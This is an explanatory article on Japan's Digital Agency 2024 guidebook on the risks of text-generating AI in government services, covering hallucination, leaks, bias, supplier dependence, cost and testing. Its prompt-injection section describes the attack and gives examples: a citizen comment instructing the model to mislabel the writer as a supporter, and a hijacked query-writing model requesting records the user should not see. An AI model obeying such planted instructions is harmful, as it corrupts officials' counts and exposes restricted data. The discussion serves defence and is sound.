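# Japan's Digital Agency guidebook on the risks of text-generating AI in government

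## What the guidebook is and what it covers

The *Guidebook for Countering Risks of Using Text-Generating AI (α Version)* (originally *テキスト生成AI利活用におけるリスクへの対策ガイドブック（α版）*) is a 56-page technical document that Japan's Digital Agency published in May 2024. It is for officials who plan, buy, build or run government information systems that contain text-generating AI. The text such AI generates includes program code, labels and converted data as well as prose. For each stage of a government IT project, from the first plan to daily operation, the guidebook describes the problems this kind of AI can cause and what the officials in charge can do about them.

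The Digital Agency leads the digitisation of Japan's central government. Its legal basis is the Basic Act on the Formation of a Digital Society, summarised in the Japan AI Safety Institute's *Fact Sheet of AI Safety in Japan 2024* (2025). In a report on its staff's use of AI, the Digital Agency (2025) said it had about 1,200 employees and described its task as promoting generative AI throughout government while managing the risks.

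### Origin, dates and status

In June 2023 the digital minister, Taro Kono, told The Japan Times (2023) that he expected "a big benefit" from generative AI in ministries, provided they handled the data with care. For example, an official could feed a white paper into a program and get back a summary or a set of slides. That same month the agency ran a practical session on connecting ChatGPT's underlying model to office work. In *Hands-on Session for Building ChatGPT into Work*, the instructor, Naoya Osugi (2023), warned participants that nobody could know the value of that morning's ideas until someone built and tested them.

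Local governments were also adopting generative AI, but at very different rates. By the end of 2023, 51.1% of prefectures, 40.0% of the large designated cities and 9.4% of other municipalities had introduced it, according to the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Adoption of Generative AI in Local Governments* (2024).

Central ministries already had a rule on confidential information, which the guidebook restates as it stood in April 2024. A ministry that wanted to put such information into a generative AI service needed a contract that secured the required protections, which a supplier's standard terms generally did not provide. It also had to follow the government's rules on cloud services, for example by choosing from a register of services that had passed a security assessment. It then had to report to the government's AI strategy team and obtain approval. The rule set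 conditions for using a service but gave ministries little help in designing one.

The agency's own evidence came from technical trials it ran from December 2023 to March 2024 with staff from central ministries, the agency itself and some local governments. It describes them in *In fiscal 2023, we conducted a technology validation for the appropriate use of generative AI*. The agency wanted to learn how officials should use generative AI, which services the technology could improve, and how much it was likely to improve them.

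The trials had two parts. In one, the agency gave officials a chat tool with a choice of several language models and looked at whether the tool improved their work. In the other, it tested particular applications one by one. It then published an overall report with questionnaire results and an account of each application, along with a list of prompts posted by the contractor's help desk and a sample of test cases. It released the test cases almost unprocessed because it was still working out how to construct them and how far testing should go, questions that take up much of the guidebook.

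The agency's overall trial report is dated 17 May 2024. The agency issued the guidebook on 29 May and corrected minor errors in it on 30 May and 10 June. The guidebook draws its risks from the applications considered in these trials and cautions that it does not cover text-generating AI as a whole. That caution is warranted because four months of trials is a narrow base for general advice.

The guidebook is officially "reference material", which ministries had no duty to follow. Its cover page mentions a plan to consider moving it into the Digital Society Promotion Standard Guidelines, the documents that govern how ministries build and manage information systems. In June 2025 the agency announced that it would incorporate the contents into DS-920, a binding guideline on procuring and using generative AI.

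### The selection rule

The guidebook covers only the risks it classes as specific to text-generating AI. It leaves risks shared with ordinary IT, or with AI in general, to two other documents, and asks readers to keep both at hand. By its own account, most of the risks connected with text-generating AI are shared ones, so an official who read only the guidebook would miss most of them.

One companion document is DS-120, the Practical Guidebook to the government's standard guidelines on digital administration, which explains how to plan and run a government IT project. The other is the AI Guidelines for Business, version 1.0, which the communications and economy ministries issued in April 2024. Yusuke Iino (2024), in *On the AI Guidelines for Business (Version 1.0)*, identifies their Japanese predecessors as separate government guidelines on developing AI (2017), using it (2019) and governing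 it (2022).

The AI Guidelines for Business are voluntary and apply to organisations that develop AI, provide it or use it in their work. They rest on ten principles: human-centredness, safety, fairness, privacy, security, transparency, accountability, education, fair competition and innovation. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *AI Guidelines for Business Appendix* (2025) adds practical methods and points to a checklist that each organisation can adapt. Under the appendix's risk-based approach, organisations concentrate their effort where the risk is greatest and need not carry out every item. The guidelines have since reached version 1.2, dated 31 March 2026 in the ministry's *AI Guidelines for Business, Supplementary Material* (2026).

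The guidebook relies on these principles without restating them. Its procurement chapter tells officials to take them into account when writing requirements, but it lists only nine of the ten, leaving out accountability without giving a reason.

The guidebook is meant to cover risks peculiar to text-generating AI, but in practice it also includes risks that the technology makes markedly worse. Some other AI systems can also return different answers to the same input, but the guidebook includes this risk because it affects most text-generating AI and has large consequences. It includes incomplete testing, a problem in all software, because inputs in everyday language make complete testing much harder and call for unusual remedies. It also covers errors in sorting and labelling, although specialists had discussed them for years before language models. It gives only marginal attention to bias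 and leaks of confidential data, because it treats neither as peculiar to this technology.

The guidebook covers only text-generating AI because most of the information officials exchange at work is text, and because the agency was still testing generative AI for images, sound and video, according to the guidebook's web page.

### The intended readers

To say whom they are addressing, the authors borrow a classification from the Machine Learning Quality Management Guidelines of Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology. It has seven roles, running from the companies that train foundation models (large general-purpose models that others adapt) to citizens who never touch a service but feel its effects. The guidebook is for two of the seven:

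- A *service developer* adapts a trained foundation model to a purpose, often by equipping it with instructions that steer it towards the task.
- A *service provider* runs the resulting service.

The guidebook is meant for officials whether their ministry does this work itself or pays a contractor to do it. It does not cover the risks of foundation model developers, such as the origin of training data and the rights attached to it, or risks that arise on the side of end users, such as deepfakes.

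The guidebook and the AI Guidelines for Business name roles differently, which can confuse people who use both. An "AI provider" in the AI Guidelines for Business builds AI into a system or service. The guidebook calls this role the "service developer" and matches its own "service provider" to the "AI business user" in the AI Guidelines for Business.

### Basic terms and the four uses

Most text-generating AI runs on a large language model, a neural network with very many parameters trained on very large amounts of text. Some, including certain machine translation systems, uses older kinds of network. The word "large" can also mislead, because researchers are working to shrink language models.

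A *prompt* is the text that a user or program gives a language model as input. Developers used to retrain a model for each new task, but with a large language model they can often switch from translation to summary or classification by changing only the prompt. The model handles text in *tokens*, units that are often smaller than a word, and suppliers commonly charge by the number of input and output tokens.

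Throughout, the guidebook also distinguishes *online processing*, in which the system calls the model while the user waits, from *batch processing*, in which it runs the model beforehand on many items and stores the results. Batch processing gives staff a chance to inspect the results before anyone relies on them.

The authors assume four uses:

1. **Chat.** A user converses with the model online. ChatGPT is the best-known case, and the authors stress that text-generating AI has other uses.
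2. **Batch text processing.** The model labels, converts, translates, summarises or drafts large numbers of texts. One example is sorting the comments that citizens send in on a proposed policy.
3. **Help with search.** The model assists a search engine online, for instance by interpreting a citizen's question or summarising the results.
4. **Queries and code from plain language.** A user describes what is wanted in everyday words and the model writes the program or database query. An official could ask for the male population of Tokyo in a given month and get the figure from the database, with no need to know the query language.

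The fourth use shows why the guidebook separates uses. A model that answers a question about staff numbers from memory may invent a figure, but if it writes a query instead, the figure comes from the database and the remaining danger is that the query is wrong.

### The three forms of provision

The guidebook also groups uses of AI by how a ministry obtains it. A ministry can subscribe to a finished service such as ChatGPT or GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant. It can call a model from a cloud supplier such as Microsoft or Amazon through a web API, an interface that lets one program use another over a network. Or it can obtain the model itself and run it on rented or owned machines. The table summarizes the guidebook's comparison.

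| Form of provision | Cost of development | Room to adapt | Cost of operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished service | Almost none, but unsuitable for adding AI to an existing system | Usually little; more under a direct contract with the supplier | Roughly the subscription fee |
| Web API | Low for simple access; much trial and testing when the AI goes into an existing system | Widest choice of models | Usually rises with the amount of text, and is hard to estimate |
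| Model run by the buyer | Highest | Fewer models, probably excluding the best; most freedom over network and security | Usually highest, except perhaps under very heavy use |

The guidebook recommends considering the three in that order, citing two government maxims: avoid building too much yourself, and use the cloud by default. It accepts that very sensitive information or special requirements can justify running the model in-house. The choice has to be made early because the budget depends on it.

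### The five project stages

The chapters follow the checklists in DS-120, so that an official can read the two documents side by side. Each stage has its own chapter:

- **Planning a new service:** which tasks suit text-generating AI, and whether the idea is technically feasible.
- **Before the budget request:** what each form of provision costs and where a ministry can save.
- **Before procurement:** what quality to demand from the supplier.
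- **Design and development:** how to test the output.
- **Operation:** what to monitor once people use the service, including changes in the model itself.

The guidebook arranges its budget chapter by form of provision and its procurement and operation chapters by use, so readers need to know both to find the relevant advice. Three appendix chapters cover material that the guidebook treats as intricate and likely to date quickly: the risks of each form of provision, ways to improve an existing search service, and automatic methods for measuring how similar two texts are.

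### Why the guidebook is an "alpha version"

The guidebook is an "alpha version", an early release that its makers expect to change. It states that, as of May 2024, too little knowledge had accumulated to write a practical framework or checklist, so it could only offer points to bear in mind. The agency had no tested procedure for choosing a form of provision. It also could not recommend a reliable way to estimate the cost of a web API, because it lacked data on how far that cost might rise above the first estimate as developers lengthened their prompts.

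They close with seven areas in which the guidebook most needs a working framework or checklist:

1. **Choosing a form of provision:** criteria that weigh the planned use, security requirements and value for money.
2. **Reducing costs:** concrete steps and an action plan for each form of provision.
3. **Risk management planning:** a detailed process for identifying risks, assessing them and preparing a response.
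4. **Testing non-functional requirements:** standards and test methods for qualities such as response time, as distinct from what the system does.
5. **Quality assurance:** methods and tools for assessing quality and keeping it up.
6. **User feedback:** a systematic way to collect it, analyse it and turn it into improvements.
7. **Quality management in operation:** a process that makes clear who is responsible once the service is running.

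These gaps span the whole project, from the first choice of product to the running service. The plan was to fill them by revising the guidebook as trials continued. *In fiscal 2024, we conducted technical verification and environmental improvements* describes the further trials the agency ran the following year. But the guidebook never got past its alpha version. The agency made only two rounds of minor corrections to the text, both in its first fortnight, before announcing the move into DS-920.

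## The risks it names, from hallucination to supplier dependence

The guidebook's discussion of risks is split between the chapters on project stages and an appendix that covers each of the three forms of provision under six headings: licensing, ease of procurement, confidentiality, model updates, vendor lock-in and cost. How much space a risk gets depends largely on whether the authors consider it specific to text-generating AI. Hallucination gets a worked example and a remedy, while prompt injection is mentioned only in part of one caption.

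### Hallucination

A *hallucination* is a plausible model answer that is false or has no basis. The guidebook gives the example of asking a model how many people work in the Digital Agency's AI team. The training data does not contain the figure, so the model may return an arbitrary number. According to the guidebook, a model may not have reliably learned even the facts that are in its training data.

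The guidebook's remedy is to have the model write a query, so that the count comes from the personnel database rather than the model's memory. Developers must give the model the definitions of the database's tables and columns, or it cannot write accurate queries.

This is sound advice wherever a reliable database exists, but a wrong query can be hard to spot. A query that includes former staff or reads last year's table still returns an exact-looking number, and an official who does not know the query language would have difficulty noticing the error. Many answers are in documents rather than tables. For these, the appendix suggests that the model write its reply from search results and show the source, a function that Tokyo's Edogawa ward had introduced on its website.

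The authors also say that this kind of failure is certain when the answer is absent from the training data, although their own example says only that a model "may" invent a figure. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures something close to this. Its test has 3,000 open-answer questions, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. For Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, released in October 2026, the firm defines the hallucination rate as:

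wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partly correct answers + questions the model declined)

A model that gave a wrong answer whenever it didn't know the right one would score 100%. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 4% and its Gemini 4 Carbon 11%. On an earlier set of questions, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 88% and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 48%, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro boast best-in-class multimodal reasoning*. Scores from the two sets are not strictly comparable, because Artificial Analysis has since removed questions that had become too easy.

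So the failure is not certain, and its frequency depends heavily on the model. The test cannot separate facts that were missing from the training data from facts that the model failed to recall. A low rate also does not prove knowledge, because a model that declined every question would score zero. In an earlier round, a very small model, MiniCPM5-1B, had the lowest rate, at 1%. The guidebook's remedy still applies, because although a model that says it does not know the size of the AI team is safer than one that guesses, the official still needs the number.

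### Leaks of confidential information

Many officials' first worry about ChatGPT was that confidential text typed into it might reach outsiders. The guidebook explains that developers train a model to produce text resembling its training data, so if a supplier trains on what users type, the model might later reproduce it for someone else. But it argues that data can leak from an online service in many other ways, and that the defences are the usual ones of reading the terms, negotiating the contract and securing the system. It therefore classes confidentiality as a general risk. For a web API, it adds only that officials should establish where and how the supplier stores data. For a model that the ministry runs itself, the entry on confidentiality reads "nothing in particular".

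The rules on sensitive information came from an agreement between ministries on the use of ChatGPT and similar services. The ministries concluded it on 8 May 2023 and revised it on 15 September 2023 (*Agreement on the Business Use of ChatGPT and Other Generative AI (Version 2.1)*, 2025). The agreement kept such information out of services offered on standard terms because, according to the draft of the September revision, ministries usually cannot get special treatment from these suppliers on security or data handling.

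According to a government Q&A on the agreement, staff needed only approval under their ministry's own rules to use generative AI with information that needed no protection ("class 1"), though the Q&A warns that entering even this information in bulk could cause leaks. They could use "class 2" information only after a risk analysis, and not in services offered on standard terms. The Q&A's examples are drafts of white papers and other documents due for publication, preparation for public international conferences, replies to questions from local government staff, and help with software.

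Besides choosing a suitable cloud service, for instance from the security-assessed register (ISMAP), the ministry had to get its plan for class 2 information past the AI Strategy Team, whose secretariat sat in the Cabinet Office and the Digital Agency. The reporting form asked the ministry to confirm that it would:

- tell users that the service relied on generative AI;
- make clear who was responsible for any further use of the output;
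- limit the service at first to groups such as national and local officials;
- assess the risks of the training data, the likely prompts and the social effects of the output;
- log prompts and outputs, and give users a way to send feedback;
- tell members of the public, if they were to use the service, that it was a trial, and obtain their consent.

In March 2025 the ministries redirected these reports to a new inter-ministry body.

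The conditions are much more concrete than anything the guidebook says about leaks. They also show that the government did not uniformly treat leakage as an ordinary IT risk. The Q&A justifies reporting by the risks specific to generative AI, for which it refers to a May 2023 paper by the government's AI Strategy Council. Slides by the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications reproduce the council's seven risks, starting with leaks of confidential information and misuse of personal data.

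The guidebook's position is still defensible, because although training on users' input is specific to machine learning, a contract that forbids it is an ordinary remedy. The phrase "nothing in particular" is harder to defend, because running a model in-house keeps text away from an outside supplier but does not stop the system from showing one official a document meant for another.

### Prompt injection

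*Prompt injection* is an attack in which someone places instructions in text that a model will read, and the model follows them instead of its developer's. The attack is possible because a language model receives both the developer's instructions and the material it processes as text.

The guidebook mentions prompt injection only in the caption to a sample prompt. The sample is for processing a citizen's comment on an imaginary policy of giving cats the vote in national elections. The model must return whether the writer agrees and what the writer suggests, in two labelled fields. According to the caption, a system that passes only the suggestion on to the user is more resistant to prompt injection, but not immune.

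The technique helps because the system discards anything the model writes outside the expected field, but an attacker can still influence what goes in that field. A comment might contain an instruction to record the writer as a supporter, or to replace the suggestion with an advertisement, and the result would still have the right format. If staff later count supporters, their total will include anyone falsely labeled this way.

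The guidebook gives prompt injection little space. Its introduction says that most security checks for text-generating AI are the same as for existing systems, and prompt injection does resemble SQL injection, an old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. But programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by passing commands and data to the database separately, and prompts have no equally dependable separation. By the guidebook's own rule for selecting risks, prompt injection therefore has a stronger claim to inclusion than wrong labels or incomplete tests, which it covers at length.

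The omission also matters for the uses the guidebook recommends. Public comments come from strangers, and a hijacked model that writes database queries could request records the user should not see. The guidebook does not tell designers to restrict which tables such a model can reach. Its procedure for public comments has staff read every comment themselves and check the model's labels afterwards, which is a safeguard, though apparently an unintended one. Two months later, in July 2024, a team at Japan's Information-technology Promotion Agency issued a *Guideline for Introducing and Operating Text-Generating AI* as part of a project on the technology's security risks.

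### Bias

Bias comes up in three places, each time as part of another subject.

The guidebook warns that a ministry chatbot that lets citizens ask anything may produce discriminatory remarks, false information or opinions that the ministry does not hold. It expresses doubt that a disclaimer would lower citizens' expectations enough, and advises ministries to consider a search service instead, or at least to confine the chatbot to a stated subject.

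The guidebook also warns officials against depending too heavily on one model for ideas, because the model's biases will shape what it proposes. It adds that staff and outside experts have biases too and call for the same care.

The guidebook also warns that evaluators' knowledge, experience and cultural background affect which model outputs they accept, so a ministry may discover only after launch that its service is not good enough. The guidebook proposes explicit criteria and several independent evaluators, but concedes that evaluators who share a bias will not correct one another.

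The guidebook's remark about staff and experts is true, but it overlooks a difference in scale. A ministry that consults five experts will probably hear five different sets of prejudices, while five ministries using the same model may all receive the same set. Elsewhere, the guidebook notes that developers train models on human judgements of which answers are desirable, and that developers decide what "desirable" means. It says this may be a reason to choose one model over another, but does not connect it with bias.

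The guidebook has a larger gap on decisions about individuals. For AI that screens applications, it raises the question of how many wrong acceptances and wrong rejections a ministry can tolerate, but not whether some groups are wrongly rejected more often than others. For that, officials have to turn to the fairness principle in the AI Guidelines for Business.

### Updates and lock-in under the three forms of provision

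The remaining risks come from depending on a supplier, and they differ with the form of provision.

| Form of provision | Model updates | Vendor lock-in | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished service | Behaviour can change, and the ministry can do little about it | Prompts, chat histories and settings may be hard to move | Easy to forecast; hard to tell whether the benefit justifies it |
| Web API | The supplier may retire a model before the ministry has tested a successor | Prompts need retuning, and connections need changing | Hard to forecast |
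| Model run by the buyer | "Nothing in particular" | Strong if other cloud suppliers do not support the model | Likely to be very high |

The makers of many finished services rent a model from a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic through a cloud platform, so a change to the model can change the service. As evidence, the guidebook links to the data from a 2023 study by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* The study compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on identical tasks. GPT-4's accuracy in telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, while GPT-3.5's rose. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran as delivered fell from 52% to 10%, mainly because the June version added formatting marks around the code.

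For ready-made services, the guidebook advises against any use in which a change in the model's behaviour would be dangerous. A ministry has more control with a web API, because its developers can run their real prompts through the new model before the supplier withdraws the old one, or release the new model to a random group of users and compare their results with those of the other users. The safest course is to show users only output that staff have already tested.

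The guidebook also advises measuring the effect of an update before paying for protection, because models generally improve. Measuring first is sensible, but the reason is weak, since a ministry's service may depend on one task that gets worse even as models generally improve. The 2023 study found that a model can get worse at a task while a related model gets better, and that a harmless-looking change of format can stop a program from working.

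"Nothing in particular" is fair for a model the buyer runs, but only in the sense that the model stays the same until the buyer replaces it. The buyer has to decide when an ageing model is no longer good enough.

The guidebook tells officials to limit lock-in with finished services by checking whether the supplier discloses the exact model and version, whether it hides part of the prompt or the settings, and whether users can export their chat histories and saved prompts. With that information, officials can reproduce much of the service elsewhere.

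To switch between web APIs, developers have to adapt the request format, network settings and credentials, which is routine. They also have to rewrite prompts, because models respond best to different wording. Anthropic's API at the time, for example, gave special meaning to a marker that opened the user's turn. A framework such as LangChain can hide differences between suppliers, but the guidebook cautions that a ministry may then become locked into the framework.

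The guidebook's main answer to supplier dependence is testing, on the grounds that a ministry able to test a replacement thoroughly has largely solved the part of lock-in specific to text-generating AI. This is persuasive for that part, because a good set of test cases belongs to the ministry and works with any supplier. Testing does not help with long contracts or staff who know only one product, which the guidebook leaves to general IT guidance.

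### Cost

Ready-made services usually charge by account, so their cost is easy to forecast. The guidebook also points out the less visible work of opening and closing accounts as staff arrive, move and leave, and suggests connecting the service to the government's existing login system.

Suppliers of web APIs usually set separate prices for input and output tokens, because output generally needs more computing:

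cost = number of requests × (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price)

An official preparing a budget knows only the current prices. OpenAI charges $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). At those prices, 100,000 requests with 2,000 tokens of input and 500 of output cost $3,600. If testing then showed that the answers were poor, and the developers added 4,000 tokens of reference material to each prompt, the same number of requests would cost $6,800. With GPT-6.2 Sol, at $2 and $10, both totals would be a quarter as large, provided the answers were good enough.

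Newer models have made costs harder to forecast because they can produce "reasoning" tokens while working towards an answer, which Artificial Analysis now counts as a separate part of the cost of a task. Prices also change between generations. In September 2026 the firm reported that GPT-6 Astra cost two and a half times as much per token as GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, was 20% cheaper than GPT-6 Astra. A ministry that has to change models may therefore face a different price as well as different behaviour.

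The guidebook recommends a pessimistic cost estimate based on token counts from early tests. Developers can also cap the length of inputs and outputs, which fixes the maximum cost of one request, and limit the number of requests. These measures protect the budget, but a low cap can cut an answer short, and a limit on requests can turn users away. The guidebook describes fixed-price plans as expensive and suited only to heavy use. Answering users with output tested in advance avoids most of the uncertainty about cost, because the ministry then pays for the model's work in planned batches.

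When a ministry runs its own model, the main cost risk is hardware. In 2024, worldwide demand made graphics processors, the chips that run large models, expensive and sometimes unobtainable. The guidebook predicted that smaller models would ease the problem in the near future.

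## Its advice to service designers

Designers first decide whether text-generating AI suits the task. They later decide what quality to demand from a supplier, which tests to run, and how much of the model's output users should see directly.

### Whether to use the AI

The guidebook lists six kinds of unsuitable use. Most become acceptable after a redesign.

| Unsuitable use | Example | Redesign |
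|---|---|---|
| Users expect better answers than the AI can give | A ministry chatbot that takes any question from the public | A search service that draws on prepared answers |
| People ought to do the work themselves | Fully automatic replies to public comments | Officials read the comments and the AI helps to sort them |
| The law reserves the work for qualified people | Automatic prescriptions from a description of symptoms | A doctor chooses among drafts |
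| The model lacks the facts | Asking how many people work in a team | The AI writes a query to a reliable database |
| The cost outweighs the benefit | Calling the model afresh for every request | Simpler language tools, where they suffice |
| The use breaks a principle of the AI Guidelines for Business | Depending on one model for ideas | None given |

The list mixes legal limits with matters of judgement. A prescription issued without a doctor breaks the law however good the AI is, while "too expensive" depends on figures the agency did not yet have. The list also gives no general test for work that people ought to do themselves. The argument about public comments is persuasive, but it rests on the purpose of that procedure, which is to bring citizens' views before officials, so an official with a different task would have to work out a similar argument alone. DS-920 later added a test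 for high-risk uses.

The guidebook considers open-ended chat hard to justify for the public because it doubts that disclaimers in terms of use are enough. Dai-chan, a chatbot that Osaka's authorities offered older people in 2023, showed the risk. According to AFP's *Error-prone AI chatbot dog leads Japan's elderly astray*, the chatbot, which had the character of a dog, gave the wrong date for a meeting of G7 foreign ministers. It also said the Sapporo Olympics had been postponed, although Sapporo had dropped its bid for the 2030 Games. The authorities defended Dai-chan as a way to widen communication for elderly people. That may be a fair aim, but users could still ask about the news, and nobody can test answers on every subject in advance. The national government has not given up on terms of use, and a March 2026 proposal for revising DS-920 included internal notes on drafting them for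 public AI systems.

The guidebook's preferred alternative is a search service, which can do better than older government chatbots. Those chatbots often held few answers, picked single words out of a question and ignored the rest. A model can improve the search service without answering users directly, for instance by writing the questions that each prepared answer would fit, or by building a dictionary of synonyms.

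The redesign for public comments leaves a great deal of work to officials:

1. Officials read every comment and list the types of opinion they find.
2. The AI splits each comment into separate points, because one comment often makes several.
3. The AI labels each point with one of the types.
4. Officials go through the points under each label and check that they belong there.
5. Officials closely reread any point without a label, since it may be an opinion they missed.

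A comment on a proposed recycling charge might support the charge, ask for an exemption for large families and complain about noisy lorries. If nobody had listed noise as a type in step 1, that point should come back without a label, and an official would read it again. The first reading therefore does not have to be perfect, which should ease the strain on staff, according to the guidebook. Checking labels is extra work, though quicker than assigning them. The method aims to miss fewer opinions when there are many comments, and it may not save any time. Its weakest point is step 2, because no later step will recover any part of a comment that the model drops. A simple program could check for such omissions by comparing the pieces with the original.

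In the prescription example, the AI drafts several prescriptions and the doctor picks the best, if any is suitable. The guidebook calls this a simplified illustration and tells designers to study the professional's actual work first. It does not discuss the risk that a hurried doctor will consider only the drafted treatments.

A sensible redesign may still fail with real data, and a ministry may discover this only after signing a contract. Officials can reduce the risk by trying short prompts on the free web versions of several models, without help from a supplier. The guidebook suggests including the expected data in these prompts. Because the services are public, this can only mean data that needs no protection.

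### Setting the standard before buying

A ministry that hires a contractor has to define an acceptable answer in its requirements, or the contractor may deliver something worse than officials expected. In the guidebook's example of a chatbot about rubbish disposal, officials write 10 questions for each type of rubbish or method of disposal, add 100 questions on unrelated subjects, and require acceptable answers to at least 99% of the total. If there were 20 categories, the test would have 300 questions, and the chatbot could fail up to 3.

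The guidebook does not calculate how much a pass would prove. Suppose the questions are a random sample of real use, and let *p* be the true failure rate. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a chatbot would have only a 5% chance of 3 or fewer failures:

Σ (k = 0 to 3) C(300, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(300 − k) = 0.05

The solution is about 2.6%, so a chatbot that passes might still fail one question in 39. To show with the same confidence that its failure rate is below 1%, it would have to answer all 300 questions acceptably. These figures come from the exact (Clopper–Pearson) method. The usual normal approximation is unreliable for small tests. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) found that, in a simulation with 100 questions, the approximation's 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time.

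The overall percentage can also hide failures concentrated in one category. A chatbot can usually handle an unrelated question by declining it, so all 3 failures may fall among the 200 questions about rubbish. If all 3 concerned batteries, the chatbot would get 30% of the battery questions wrong and still pass. A separate minimum score for dangerous items would prevent this.

The bound also means little unless the test questions resemble what people really ask. In July 2026 the city of Miyoshi tried an AI that answered phone calls about sorting rubbish. Miyoshi City's *Report on the Waste-Sorting Voice AI Trial* (2026) records 93 right answers among the 130 that reviewers could judge (71.5%), and unfounded information in 5 of 175 calls. Some errors came from mishearing callers, which a typed chatbot would avoid. But in 48 of the 191 calls the city sampled, reviewers could not judge the answer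 because the city had not prepared the necessary information. Officials who write test questions from their own list of categories would probably leave such questions out.

The city of Mitoyo had already tried using ChatGPT to answer questions about rubbish disposal, in June 2023. It planned a six-month trial but stopped after five weeks, according to Sumida Ward Assembly's *Report on an Administrative Study Visit* (2023). Developers later raised the share of correct answers from 60% to about 90%, but city officials wanted nearly 100%. At 90%, they expected about one mistake every two days, and a mistake could lead someone to put rubbish out on the wrong day. Some errors were harmless, such as telling people to return food trays to the supermarket when the city collects them itself. A ministry that defines "acceptable" carefully can allow such answers and be stricter about the rest.

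The guidebook says officials will struggle to tell whether a standard is realistic. It advises them to consult several suppliers while they write the requirements, and to choose between competing proposals. If the quality suppliers consider realistic is too low, officials should conclude that the technology is not ready and consider cancelling the project. This is good advice, since Mitoyo's staff learned the technology's limits only after launch, when they were working until midnight on lists of corrections. But suppliers have a reason to be optimistic, so a ministry would do better to run its own test questions on their products than to rely on their estimates.

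A single percentage is also a poor standard when one kind of mistake is worse than another. In the guidebook's example, an AI that screens applications can wrongly approve one (a false positive) or wrongly reject one (a false negative). If wrong approvals are intolerable, a person examines every application that the AI approves. If wrong rejections are intolerable, the AI writes a reason for each rejection, and the applicant can correct the application or take it directly to a human examiner.

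How much work this saves depends on how many applications deserve approval. Suppose 900 of 1,000 do, and the AI wrongly rejects 5% of those and wrongly approves 5% of the rest. It approves 860, including 5 by mistake, and officials still have to examine all of them. It rejects 140, including 45 that deserved approval. The ministry saves 14% of its examinations, before any appeals, but almost a third of the rejected applicants have to challenge a mistake. The guidebook accepts that the savings are limited but still expects shorter waits and less work for examiners. It does not consider that some wrongly rejected applicants will give up.

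Other uses allow simpler standards. For a system that turns questions into database queries, officials can work out the right number in advance and check whether the AI returns it. For a search service, they can measure what share of the relevant documents it finds and what share of its results are relevant.

### Testing the output

A model's answers vary, so a citizen may receive a different answer from the one that passed a test. Many models have a setting that reduces this variation, but often it does not remove it. A fixed output format also helps, and lets a simple program reject anything that does not fit. According to the Tokyo Metropolitan Government (2025), the city of Chofu limits the AI in its bulky-waste service to categories the city prepared, so that not every judgement is left to the AI.

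The guidebook also recommends running each test several times, but lets the project decide how many. If an answer is wrong one time in ten, five runs will miss the error 59% of the time, while twenty will miss it only 12% of the time. Where the answer must never vary, developers can store the first one and return it whenever the same input is entered again.

Prose is harder to judge than a label or a number. To test only whether a system has the right knowledge, officials can give it multiple-choice questions and mark them automatically. For other tests, the guidebook advises them to split "quality" into narrower criteria. In retrieval-augmented generation, for example, the system searches for relevant documents and passes them to the model with the question. Evaluators can check separately whether the search found the right documents, whether every name in the answer appears in them, and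 whether the answer is easy to read. The guidebook also recommends using several independent evaluators to counter bias, though this costs more.

Automatic scoring is cheaper than having people examine every answer. Older methods such as BLEU and ROUGE count the words and phrases that an answer shares with a reference answer. They handle negation badly because "put batteries in the red box" and "do not put batteries in the red box" share almost all their words. Newer methods compare the meaning of the two texts or use a powerful model to grade the answer, which is the most expensive automatic method. Officials can use automatic scores to choose which answers people will examine.

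The remaining difficulty is that people can phrase a question in countless ways, and a small change in wording can change the answer considerably. Past enquiries make the best test cases because they are real and cheap, and Mitoyo's developers used about 3,000 questions from the trial to improve their guide. Developers of a new service have no such record. They can have a model rephrase their existing test questions, but some apparent failures will then be errors in the rephrasing. They can also confine a chatbot to one subject to reduce the number of tests they need.

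### Tested-output-only design

The guidebook's safest option is to keep the model out of the live service. In this tested-output-only design, developers run the model beforehand on a large number of expected questions, and staff test the results. The live service then looks up stored answers, so users see only text that has passed the tests. Replies also arrive faster, and costs are easier to predict.

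However, the service cannot answer new questions, and users gain almost nothing from the AI until the service has stored many answers. Staff also have to find and replace stored answers whenever the rules change. The guidebook acknowledges that the result is much like an old scripted chatbot with AI helping to write the script. Mitoyo's officials similarly considered turning their 3,000 questions into a conventional chatbot.

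People rarely phrase a question exactly as the developers expected, so the guidebook suggests returning the stored answer to a similar one. A common method turns each question into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measures the angle between two vectors:

similarity = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

Vectors that point the same way score 1. The service returns the stored answer if the score passes a chosen threshold.

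This is the weak point of the design, because an accurate answer may not answer the question asked. *Similarity Is Not Validity* (2026) explains that an added condition can change the required answer while hardly changing the question's vector. "How do I throw away a phone battery?" and "How do I throw away a swollen phone battery?" are nearly identical, but the second may need a different answer. If the second question scores as more similar to the first than a harmless rewording does, any threshold that accepts the rewording will also accept the wrong match.

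Engineers have measured the problem in semantic caches, which save money by reusing a model's earlier answers to similar questions. *TweakLLM* (2025) tested pairs of questions from Quora and found that, with a similarity threshold of 0.70, about 10% of the reused answers did not fit the new question. *Generative Caching for Structurally Similar Prompts and Responses* (2025) tested shopping requests that differed only in details such as the item, and found that every answer a standard cache reused was wrong. Questions about rubbish follow the same pattern, since "How do I throw away a…?" can end in hundreds of ways.

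A stricter threshold reduces the errors but leaves more questions without an answer. Right and wrong matches overlap so heavily that no single threshold works well, as *Asynchronous Verified Semantic Caching for Tiered LLM Architectures* (2026) notes. A method called vCache instead learns how the chance of a correct match rises with similarity. *MVR-cache* (2026) gives the formula:

chance of a correct match = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−γ(s − t)))

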